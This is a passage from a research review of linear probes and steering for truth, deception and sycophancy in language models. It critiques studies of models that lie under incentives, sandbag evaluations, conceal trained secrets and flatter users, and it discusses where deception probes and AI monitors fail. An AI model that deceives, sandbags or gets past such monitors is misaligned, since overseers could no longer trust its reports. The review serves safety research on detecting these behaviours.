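| All domains together | Each domain | About as high as the best single-domain probe |

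The high scores among the five types are good evidence of a shared direction, since arithmetic, statements about Peter Pan and moral judgements have little else in common. The probes also transferred to some older tests in which a model lies to achieve a goal, such as concealing insider trading.

The 0.55 on sycophantic lies is harder to interpret. The probes were trained on whole sentences, but the sycophantic replies only name a letter, as in "I believe the best answer is (D)". A useful control would test the same probes on wrong letters the model chooses when no user has given an opinion. If the probes miss those as well, the failure comes from multiple-choice answers or hard questions and has little to do with sycophancy.

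### A separate concept or a reversed label

An AUROC of 0.28 is further from chance than 0.55 is, and reversing the probe's scores would turn it into 0.72. A probe for an unrelated concept should score about 0.5, so the expectation-inverted probe has learned something connected with truth. Its AUROC is below 0.5 because true statements are labelled as lies in its training data. A probe that had learned only literal truth from that data would have an AUROC near 0 on the five ordinary types.

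A reversed label can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained on the ordinary types would then also score near 0 on the expectation-inverted set, and they score about 0.55. Both results would make sense if the probes combine two properties, as they did with negation. Let t be the direction for literal truth and e the direction for doing what the user asked. In the ordinary sets, a true reply also does what the user asked, so a probe learns t + e. In the inverted set, an "honest" reply is false but does what the user asked, so a probe learns e − t. These two directions can be perpendicular, as those for affirmative and negated statements were at some layers. Transfer then depends on which property varies more in the test data, and that property may differ between the two sets.

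*The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates such a mixture in a controlled game. A model has to report a secret bit (0 or 1) correctly to an ally and wrongly to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for always coincide, so a probe can't tell them apart. In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations. The first result looks as if the model had lost or hidden the truth, but the truth was still there to be read. (The prompt states the secret bit, so the second probe may only have read a copy of it.)

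The activations could also reverse. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and non-factual by the end, perhaps because it has taken on a role. If a request to play a dishonest person fully reversed the activations, the ordinary probes would score near 1 on the inverted set, so a partial reversal might produce 0.55.

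Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained separate probes to predict whether a model would answer "True" or "False" when told to be honest and when told to deceive. The probes worked under both instructions, but they may use different directions. Llama-3.1-8B's answers to simple affirmative statements matched the facts 97% of the time under the honest instruction and 10% under the deceptive one, so a probe could also predict most of the deceptive answers by detecting whether each statement is true and reversing the result.

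A better test would label all the statements by literal truth, train one probe on ordinary and "dishonest person" prompts together, and try it on new topics and other dishonest roles. Success would mean that the model has a shared representation of truth under both kinds of prompt, and that most of the 0.28 came from the labels.

### Cosines weighted by variance

Ordinary cosines predict these transfer results poorly. Most are close to zero, even for pairs of probes that transfer almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the data, which they estimate vary appreciably along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes' weights can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions without affecting any score.

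They therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probe directions a and b, and a matrix Σ that holds the variances and covariances of the test activations, it is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb).

For example, if two dimensions have variances of 100 and 1 and no covariance, the directions (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary dot product of 1 − 4 = −3. Each has a squared length of 5, so their ordinary cosine is −0.6. Weighting each dimension by its variance makes the dot product 100 − 4 = 96 and each squared length 100 + 4 = 104, so the cosine becomes 0.92. The probes rank examples in much the same order despite the negative ordinary cosine, because nearly all the variation lies along the first dimension, where both directions have the same component.

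The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator is the covariance of the scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine predicted the transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly to be expected, because one probe in each pair comes from the test domain and separates its classes almost perfectly, so its scores nearly match the labels. If the other probe's scores correlate highly with these, that probe also separates the classes well, which is what AUROC measures.

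Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this nearly straight-line relation to future work, but a simple case explains much of it. Suppose the test domain's own probe reproduces the labels exactly, the two classes are equally large, and the other probe's scores are normally distributed within each class. If the correlation is r, the separation d′ is 2r/√(1 − r²), and the formula from the constructed example converts d′ to an AUROC. Correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 give AUROCs of 0.50, 0.79 and 0.97, which lie almost exactly on a line.

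The R² of 0.98 therefore largely restates the transfer results. The weighted cosine also can't be used to predict transfer to a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of that lie. It is still a useful check on low ordinary cosines, like those Azizian and colleagues found between tasks.

### Removing directions in stages

To find directions at different levels of generality, Ying and colleagues adapted INLP, the method of repeated probing. Their version, Stratified INLP, has three steps:

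1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the activations, and repeat until there are five general directions.
2. Do the same for groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional sets, to find directions that only a group shares.
3. Train probes on what remains, using one domain at a time.

The first general direction correctly classified from 85% of examples (logical claims) to 100% (insider trading), depending on the domain. After the first two steps, directions from a single domain were still accurate in that domain, but most were close to chance in the others.

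The low transfer in the last step is partly a result of the procedure, because the earlier steps keep removing directions until little shared information is left. The procedure doesn't guarantee that each domain will still contain information that separates true claims from false ones. Any such information could come from a domain's own truth direction or from a quirk of the dataset, such as the "not" in Gemini's false sentences. Testing claims of the same type from another source would help to tell these apart.

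As with ordinary INLP, the number of rounds doesn't measure how many truth directions the model has. The number of shared directions that Ying and colleagues removed also varies between parts of their paper, from 14 to 22.

To look for directions of intermediate generality, they used LEACE to erase one truth type, trained new probes on every domain, and measured transfer again. Probes fell to chance on the erased type, as LEACE guarantees. The other types' probes still worked perfectly in their own domains, but they could transfer to some domains and fail on others, depending on both the type erased and the type used for training. This suggests that different groups of domains share different directions, since the pattern is hard to explain with one general direction or a separate one for each domain.

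The perfect scores within domains are weaker evidence, because LEACE removes only one dimension for a yes-or-no label. Suppose the directions for two domains have a cosine of 0.95, and each domain has a separation d′ of 8. With equal noise in all directions, erasing the first domain's direction leaves √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 of the second domain's separation, or 2.5. A new probe on the second domain can still reach an AUROC of 0.96, even though the two directions were almost the same.

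Ying and colleagues also fitted a model of the overlaps in which any group of domains can share a subspace. The model assumes that the success of a probe trained on one domain and tested on another is the sum of what the two domains share. The best fit gave the largest subspaces to groups of three to six domains. But the fit penalises the total size of the subspaces, which favours sharing because one subspace shared by many domains can account for many transfer scores. The fit is therefore weak evidence against directions that belong to only one domain.

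### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,024 factual questions to test whether these directions affect what a model writes. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They then added a direction at layer 15 and measured how this changed the difference between the two answers' log probabilities.

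On average, steering with a direction specific to one domain raised the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one by about 5% (the +0.05 mentioned earlier), while steering with the general direction lowered it by about 7% (the −0.07). The effects were largest (about +0.10 and −0.11) where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and minimal where it initially favoured the wrong one, so steering did little to correct the model's mistakes. The most effective specific directions mainly made wrong answers less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, and the wrong one more so.

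The factual questions favour the specific directions, because many of the 14 came from factual datasets, whereas the general direction also reflects sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even worse than the general one, so how well a direction matches the questions seems to matter more than how specific it is. Steering the model on the sycophancy questions would show whether the order reverses.

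Still, *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports a similar result without using factual questions. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to lie to rivals, a probe trained on both allies and rivals detected the truth more accurately than one trained on allies alone. But when the secret bit was 1, steering along the first probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%, while steering along the allies-only direction moved it between 16% and 93%. Neither result shows control over honesty itself, because the steering was the same in every conversation and may simply have favoured the answer "1".

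### Before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional sets and tested them on sycophantic lies. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70B and the 8B Llama, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. They conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

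The model's representation of factual truth appears to be stable across post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a truth probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it unchanged to the chat version. On six sets of factual statements, its accuracy was within four percentage points of the chat model's own probe. Steering the chat model with the base model's direction worked about as well as using the chat model's own direction. If post-training changes the geometry, the change is probably in how the model represents sycophantic replies.

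But some of the drop could come from the probes, because Ying and colleagues trained new ones for each model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how misleading this can be, using 14 prompts and a single Llama model with unchanged weights. Probes refitted for each prompt had AUROCs for the true bit between 0.08 and 1.00 with rivals, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.00. In the Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions also appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights much more strongly. Testing one fixed probe on sycophantic replies in both versions of a model would show how much of the drop remains.

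A further problem with the proposed link to behaviour is that the change in geometry can't explain where the kind of sycophancy in Ying and colleagues' dataset comes from. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five model lineages from base model to release. Every base model already showed this kind of sycophancy, which is deferring to claims in the prompt. Post-training mainly added another kind, in which the model abandons an answer after the user objects.

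Chat training might still affect the strength of the signal that carries a user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Seven of the ten heads that most strongly carry a user's stated opinion were the same in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The chat model's top ten had, on average, more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model, while the heads that retrieve the answer hardly changed. A stronger opinion signal might be what separates sycophantic replies from other falsehoods in the chat models, but nobody has tested this.

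### Two readings of the joint probe

The case for a fully general direction rests on the joint probe, which works on the five truth types and both kinds of lie. The probe may have found a direction that they all share and that single-domain probes miss. Or it may have added up separate directions, as the joint probe did in the constructed example. Ying and colleagues also raise this second possibility.

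A joint probe's success doesn't show whether a behaviour is one concept or a bundle, because the probe can work equally well whether or not the kinds it covers have much in common. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Probes transferred between the two with a loss of only 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma-3-12B, but 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet in both models, a probe trained on both kinds together matched the separate probes or beat them by at most 0.02.

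There is also some evidence of sharing at the level of attention heads. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked the attention heads of twelve models by how much their output changed with the truth of a plain statement, and again by how much it changed with the correctness of a user's opinion. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% and left accuracy on factual statements almost unchanged. But shared heads can write in different directions for different behaviours. When the user's opinion concerned a contested matter with no right answer, many of the same heads were involved, but they wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. Pandey also measured the heads before the model replied, so their output may reflect the user's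 error rather than a lie the model is about to tell.

The most direct way to decide is to train the joint probe without sycophantic lies and then test it on them. A probe trained only on ordinary truths scores about 0.6 on sycophantic lies, but its training data lacks other lies told under social pressure, such as false praise or hiding a mistake from an employer. If adding these raised the score to 0.9, the probe would have found something shared, much as adding negated statements uncovered a general direction for facts. If the score stayed near 0.6 no matter how many other lies the training included, the joint probe would more likely be a sum.

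An easier check, which needs no new data, is to reverse the labels of the sycophantic set alone, so that honest replies count as lies, and train the joint probe again. If the model has separate directions, the probe can subtract the sycophancy direction instead of adding it and score as well as before. If the model has only a shared direction, the probe can't fit both sets of labels and will fail on at least one. If the scores stayed high, the original joint probe's success would not be evidence of a shared direction, although one could still exist alongside the separate ones.

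## Deception: one detector or several

A model can deceive without stating anything false. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gives a model the job of compiling a factory's safety logs. The prompt states that a failed guard led to an injury and that reporting this would bring heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. If the model replies that the factory takes every incident seriously, the reply may be true, but it hides the answer. A model can also write something false without deceiving anyone, such as when the user wants a story.

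A perfect detector of false statements would miss an evasive reply and flag a fictional story. A deception detector has to find an intent to give the listener a false belief. The usual way to monitor an AI agent is to have another AI review its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. A deception probe could help if the agent's activations revealed an intent that its text did not.

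### A probe trained on instructions

Much of the later work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (February 2025). They took simple factual statements and supplied each one as the model's reply to two instructions. One instruction told the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other told it to pretend to be a dishonest person doing so. They then trained a logistic regression to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement.

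Since the reply is the same in both cases, the probe can't use its wording to predict the label. They also left out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe might receive "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

The training data contain no actual lies, because the researchers wrote the replies. The method assumes that the instruction to be dishonest produces an internal state that also occurs when a model deceives for other reasons. The first results supported this assumption. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that the probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out deception, including a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately doing badly on an evaluation (sandbagging). Recent models often recognise tests, so a probe validated on staged deception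 may be detecting that recognition instead.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also set a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary, harmless replies, and reported that the probe still caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-play scenarios. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens pooled across all the harmless replies instead of from each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. Since it caught fewer, the corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one would have flagged more than 1% of harmless replies. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

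### False alarms on honest text

The probe sometimes flags honest replies as deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In one of their examples, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about the 737 MAX's software problems before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, and the probe still flags the answer.

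A probe that responds to the instruction would make this mistake, because the spokesperson's instructions invite deception whatever the model then says. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with their role-playing models. The probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the true replies came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from characters such as a flat-earther. When both replies followed the same character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. A probe that responds only to the instruction should score about 0.5 in that case, because the instruction is the same for true and false replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had also trained a probe on stories in which a character either lies or tells the truth, and its AUROC fell only from 0.941 to 0.819.

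*The Truth Was Never Gone* works out how often "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree as labels. If the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate h under the honest one and d under the deceptive one, they agree on a share

½[(1 − h) + d]

of replies. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 65% when told to deceive gives 80% agreement. For the remaining 20%, a perfect detector of instructions is wrong about lying. In the paper's secret-bit game, probes trained on such instructions did not rank actual lies consistently. Among replies to rivals under the deceptive instruction, the AUROC for telling lies from truthful answers was 0.607 with one choice of wordings and 0.080 with another. The probes could also tell the instructions apart from inserted replies that never mentioned the bit, and so contained no lie.

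### Two thousand probes and sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether the probe's failures come from a badly chosen instruction pair or from using one probe for several kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts used as replies, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

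They conclude that the probes detect intent, which the instructions change, rather than content, which the facts change. But the variance shares don't show that there are several kinds of intent, because some instruction pairs may work better than others for every kind of deception. The shares also depend on which options the researchers tried. Some of their instruction pairs were about jokes and other harmless behaviour. These should make poor deception probes, and any of them among the 2,000 would increase the share due to instructions.

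The case for several kinds of deception depends on the next experiment, in which Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types from a published taxonomy, including white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies that Gemma itself had written. Five datasets came from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, which gives the model a reason to lie. The others covered behaviours such as sandbagging and trying to convince a user of something false.

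| Probe | AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Generic honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best of the deception-type probes for each dataset, chosen on that dataset | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on part of the dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

Natarajan and colleagues read the gap between 0.721 and 0.797 as evidence that deception is heterogeneous, and recommend choosing a probe for each threat or combining several. But the comparison favours the specialised probes, because it uses the same data to choose the best probe and to score it. With 27 honest and 27 deceptive replies, as in the smallest dataset, the best of 16 independent probes that had learned nothing would have an average AUROC of about 0.64 by luck. With about 200 replies, it would be 0.57. These are upper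 estimates of the effect of luck, since the real probes' errors overlap.

The single probe was also at a disadvantage because Natarajan and colleagues chose it using 50 examples from each of three datasets, none of which involved sandbagging or pressure to lie. They might have found a better one using all ten kinds of data.

Luck can't explain all of the gains. On questions about known facts that a model has a reason to lie about, the generic probe scored 0.374 and the probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697, a much larger gain than selection could produce. When the researchers split this dataset in half ten times and picked the best probe on one half, they picked the same one nine times. Across all the datasets, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance.

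The next largest gain, on a dataset where the model has to double down on its lies, is less reliable. The AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.727, but the probes' rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20. Together with sandbagging (0.518 to 0.657), these datasets account for more than half of the total gain. Natarajan and colleagues report the winning probes' ranks on the held-out halves but not their AUROCs, which would show how much of the 0.797 remains without selection.

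Natarajan and colleagues tested whether knowing the type of deception in advance helps. For each of the 16 types, they told the model either to show the behaviour or to avoid it, using different wording from the training instructions. The matching probe ranked among the top three for its own type in 8 cases, where chance would give 3, and beat the generic probe in 12. Because each matching probe was fixed in advance rather than chosen on the test data, this suggests that the probes pick up something specific to each type. But both training and testing used an instruction to show the named behaviour, so the probes may have detected the meaning of the instruction rather than the behaviour itself. Many of the other probes also scored highly on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, which Natarajan and colleagues take as a sign of a shared signal.

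Their clustering test also suggests that some types of deception have something in common. They grouped the probes by how strongly their scores correlated, and the 16 types fell into three groups and one outlier. The outlier was the probe for "counterfeit", trained with an instruction to make up fake sources or evidence. The probe for "forgery", trained with an instruction to fabricate details or evidence, was in a group with white lies. These two instructions mean nearly the same thing, so the clusters may depend on wording as much as on kinds of deception. Training several probes on paraphrases of one instruction would show how much their scores differ from wording alone.

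The near-perfect probes trained within each dataset show that honest and deceptive replies differ in Gemma's activations, though some test sets were tiny (the smallest, a fifth of its dataset, had 11 replies). They don't show that the difference changes from one kind of deception to another. The generic probe may have done badly because made-up instructions and statements about whales give a poor estimate of a direction shared by all the datasets. A leave-one-domain-out test on the ten datasets would help test this explanation, but Natarajan and colleagues did not report one.

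Cooney and colleagues trained one probe on Natarajan and colleagues' varied instructions and tested it on 31 models that lied about trivia for many different reasons. Its median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed) was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original instructions. More varied instructions therefore did not yield a better general direction, although more varied statements did for factual truth. The effect differed between models, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 in Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 in Qwen 3.5 27B.

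### Deception with and without an instruction

Luikham compared deception that a prompt asks for with deception that it only makes tempting. The instructed prompts required Llama-3.1-70B to answer honestly, fabricate or omit information. The spontaneous prompts gave it only an incentive to deceive, such as the fines for the factory, and another language model judged whether each reply was honest.

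A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. For probes trained on instructed deception, the best AUROC on spontaneous deception was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Both results are good evidence that the two kinds of deception share something inside the model. The cosine between the instructed and spontaneous directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, while unrelated directions would give about 0.01. Luikham gives no split-half reference for these cosines. Label errors also lower them, since the judge and a human rater agreed on only 85% of replies for fabrication and 82% for omission.

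Classifiers trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty transferred less well. One trained on instructed replies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but one trained on spontaneous replies recognised 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. The instructed prompts contain the word "fabrication" or "omission" and the spontaneous prompts don't, so the classifier trained on instructed replies may have learned to detect the instruction instead of the behaviour. This is more likely than fabrication having separate directions in the two settings, because then both transfers should fail.

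Directions taken from instructed deception also steered spontaneous deception. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and subtracting the instructed omission direction lowered omission from 50 to 17. These directions came from the last token of the prompt, where the instructed and spontaneous directions are almost perpendicular. Luikham reports cosines of 0.05 and 0.01, though for a slightly later layer than the ones used for steering. Here too, a low cosine did not rule out that the two kinds of deception share something inside the model.

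### A signal that crosses models and languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the strongest claim for a single signal. Activations from different models can't be compared directly, because the models have different numbers of dimensions. Nyoma therefore ran 48 neutral prompts through each model and described every other activation by its cosine similarity to each of the 48 resulting activations. Each activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, whichever model it came from, so a probe trained on one model can score activations from another.

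Deception probes trained on one of three small models, from the Qwen, Phi and SmolLM families, had an average AUROC of 0.933 on the other two. The average fell to 0.821 when the way of asking for a lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length. The results across languages did not change, and transfer between Qwen and SmolLM stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Transfer from Qwen to Phi fell from 0.96 to almost 0. The padding affected Phi unusually strongly, so the drop could be a fault of the control. Even so, only two of the three model families have solid results.

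The prompts also differed in more than length. The role-play prompts proposed a game of fiction, and the bluffing prompts told the model to make the user believe something false. A probe that detected only requests for falsehood would therefore succeed in both formats and in every language. This problem resembles the false alarms from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe. Nyoma also couldn't control Qwen's lying with the direction. Adding it to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it restored no true answers.

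These results are compatible with Natarajan and colleagues' because the studies covered very different ranges of lies. Nyoma varied the model, language and subject, but nearly all the lies were false answers to simple factual questions, given on instruction. The motives in Luikham's replies are more varied, but each reply concerns a single fact stated in the prompt. Natarajan and colleagues used one model and varied the type of deception, from lies by official spokespeople to deliberately failed tests. Transfer was best between the most similar lies, as we would expect whether deception has one direction that is hard to estimate or several that overlap.

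### Lies that come from training

In 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues collected a wider range of lies in a benchmark called Liars' Bench. Three kinds need no extra training. In these, the prompt tells the model to deceive, the model has to convince someone of a false claim, or it gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question to prevent harm. Other lies come from models with extra training. One behaves as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it, and another does badly on a test when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase. Natarajan and colleagues used only the first three kinds.

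Kretschmar and colleagues found that existing detectors were close to chance in many of these settings, but wrong labels may cause a low score. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the harm-prevention questions, and it disputed 34% of the Llama 3.3 70B replies labelled as lies. If all of those replies were honest, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.83. It is also unclear whether a model trained to lie believes anything different from what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

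Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by training 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret, think about it in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. They kept only replies where the reasoning showed the belief. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these lies, down from 0.85 on trivia lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it could still rank lies above honest replies to some extent, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

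Training doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop. The AUROC was 0.68 for an ordinary Qwen model that was prompted, not trained, to conceal its knowledge of the user's gender. This is better evidence for different kinds of deception than the ten datasets provide, because the lies about trivia and about hidden knowledge both came from prompts, and no one chose the probe to suit the test.

Another probe did well on both kinds of lie. Cooney and colleagues asked the model "did you lie?" after its reply and read the activations at its answer. They trained this probe only on lies about city locations, yet it had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted gender secret. The two kinds of lie may share a signal that appears when the model has to judge its own reply. The median AUROC fell to 0.75 on the trained secrets, so extra training seems to weaken that signal or change its direction.

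The follow-up probe also failed, with an AUROC of 0.328, when von Klinski and colleagues placed true and false replies after the same character's prompt. A flat-earther who says the Earth is round would be lying, so the model may have represented the reply as true or false according to the character's beliefs instead of its own.

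## Sycophancy: agreement and praise

A probe can show that two forms of a behaviour share a signal, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this more directly, because a researcher can change one form and see whether the other changes too. Neuropsychologists similarly infer that two abilities probably depend on different processes if one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. This pattern is called double dissociation, and *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* applies the same standard to language models. The effect has to be selective both ways, because a one-way result might only mean that B is harder to disturb than A.

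### Three behaviours and one subtraction

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, ran this test on three behaviours. Suppose a user asks what 18 − 12 is and suggests an answer:

- Sycophantic agreement: the user suggests 5, and the model answers 5.
- Genuine agreement: the user suggests 6, and the model answers 6.
- Sycophantic praise: the model flatters the user, for example by calling them brilliant, whatever answer it gives.

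A reply can combine praise with either kind of agreement. The users introduce themselves as professors, so calling them insightful for asking about 18 − 12 is excessive. Some control replies, such as "That's a passable question", have similar wording without the flattery.

If a model would answer 5 to 18 − 12 on its own, it isn't being sycophantic when it agrees with a user who says 5. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. It had to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 samples and assign it at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer. Besides arithmetic, they used eight sets of simple statements adapted from Marks and Tegmark.

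### Where the two kinds of agreement diverge

For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations at the end of replies that show it, did the same for all other replies, and took the difference between the two means. They repeated this in all nine datasets and used singular value decomposition to find the main direction that the nine difference vectors share.

In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity began to fall around layer 10, reached about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions almost always distinguished agreement from disagreement,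 but they distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement only 53% of the time, compared with 93% in late layers.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. The algebra of negation suggests another description. Let a be a direction for agreeing with the user and t a perpendicular one for giving a correct answer:

| Reply | Agreement part | Correctness part |
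|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement | +a | +t |
| Sycophantic agreement | +a | −t |
| Correct disagreement | −a | +t |
| Incorrect disagreement | −a | −t |

If the four kinds of reply are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from genuine agreement gives a direction along a + t, and doing the same for sycophantic agreement gives one along a − t. Their cosine is (a² − t²)/(a² + t²), as it was for affirmative and negated statements. The length of t is 7% of a's when the cosine is 0.99 and 93% when it is 0.07. The divergence could therefore come from a single agreement signal, present throughout, and a correctness signal that the model adds in later layers.

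### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each direction and measured all three behaviours. They added the directions for sycophantic agreement and praise, and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. The table shows the change in the target behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two, in percentage points, averaged over layers:

| Model | Direction | Target | Largest side effect |
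|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The side effects were small in the Qwen models and larger in Llama, but in every row the target behaviour changed at least three times as much as any other. Steering stayed selective even after Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the directions of the other two behaviours from the activations.

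For the two kinds of agreement, however, the starting rates could hide side effects. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model agreed with every true suggestion and almost no false ones. Adding a vector that simply made the model more agreeable would raise sycophantic agreement from near zero and leave genuine agreement at its maximum. Subtracting it would lower genuine agreement and leave sycophantic agreement near zero. One general agreement direction could therefore produce what looks like a double dissociation.

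This problem matters less for praise. Sycophantic agreement would rise if the praise direction made the model more agreeable, and genuine agreement would fall if it made the model less agreeable, but neither kind of agreement changed much in the Qwen models. However, the measure of praise was artificial. The model had to complete the words "you are" with an adjective, and a classifier judged whether the result was flattering. In a follow-up, *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) found that models mostly overpraise what users write rather than the users themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, but in only 0.3% of its replies to chemistry questions. The steering tests therefore measured one of the rarer kinds of flattery, and nobody has shown that the same direction controls the common kind.

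### Harder questions and longer conversations

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered Qwen3-30B on 2,451 prompts based on TruthfulQA, without the knowledge filter. Before steering, 49.8% of replies agreed with a false suggestion and 6.2% with a true one, so sycophantic agreement had room to rise or fall. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement direction lowered sycophantic agreement by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2. These are falls of 9% and 3% from the starting rates, so the effect is less selective than it looks in percentage points. Adding the genuine-agreement direction was more selective, raising genuine agreement by 2.9 points, almost half its starting rate, and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. A vector that only made the model more agreeable would be unlikely to have such uneven effects.

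Steering along a + t, the sum of an agreement direction and a correctness direction, would increase agreement with true suggestions while leaving agreement with false ones roughly unchanged. When a suggestion is true, agreeing and being correct lead to the same answer, so both parts favour agreement. When it is false, they lead to different answers, and the two parts roughly cancel. Steering along these directions can't show whether the model has separate mechanisms for agreeing with true and false suggestions or one agreement signal and one correctness signal, because either pair of directions can be written as combinations of the other. Tests in other settings could help distinguish the two accounts. If t represents correctness in general, subtracting it should also produce wrong answers when no user has suggested one. If a represents agreement in general, adding it should make the model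 agree with opinions that are neither right nor wrong.

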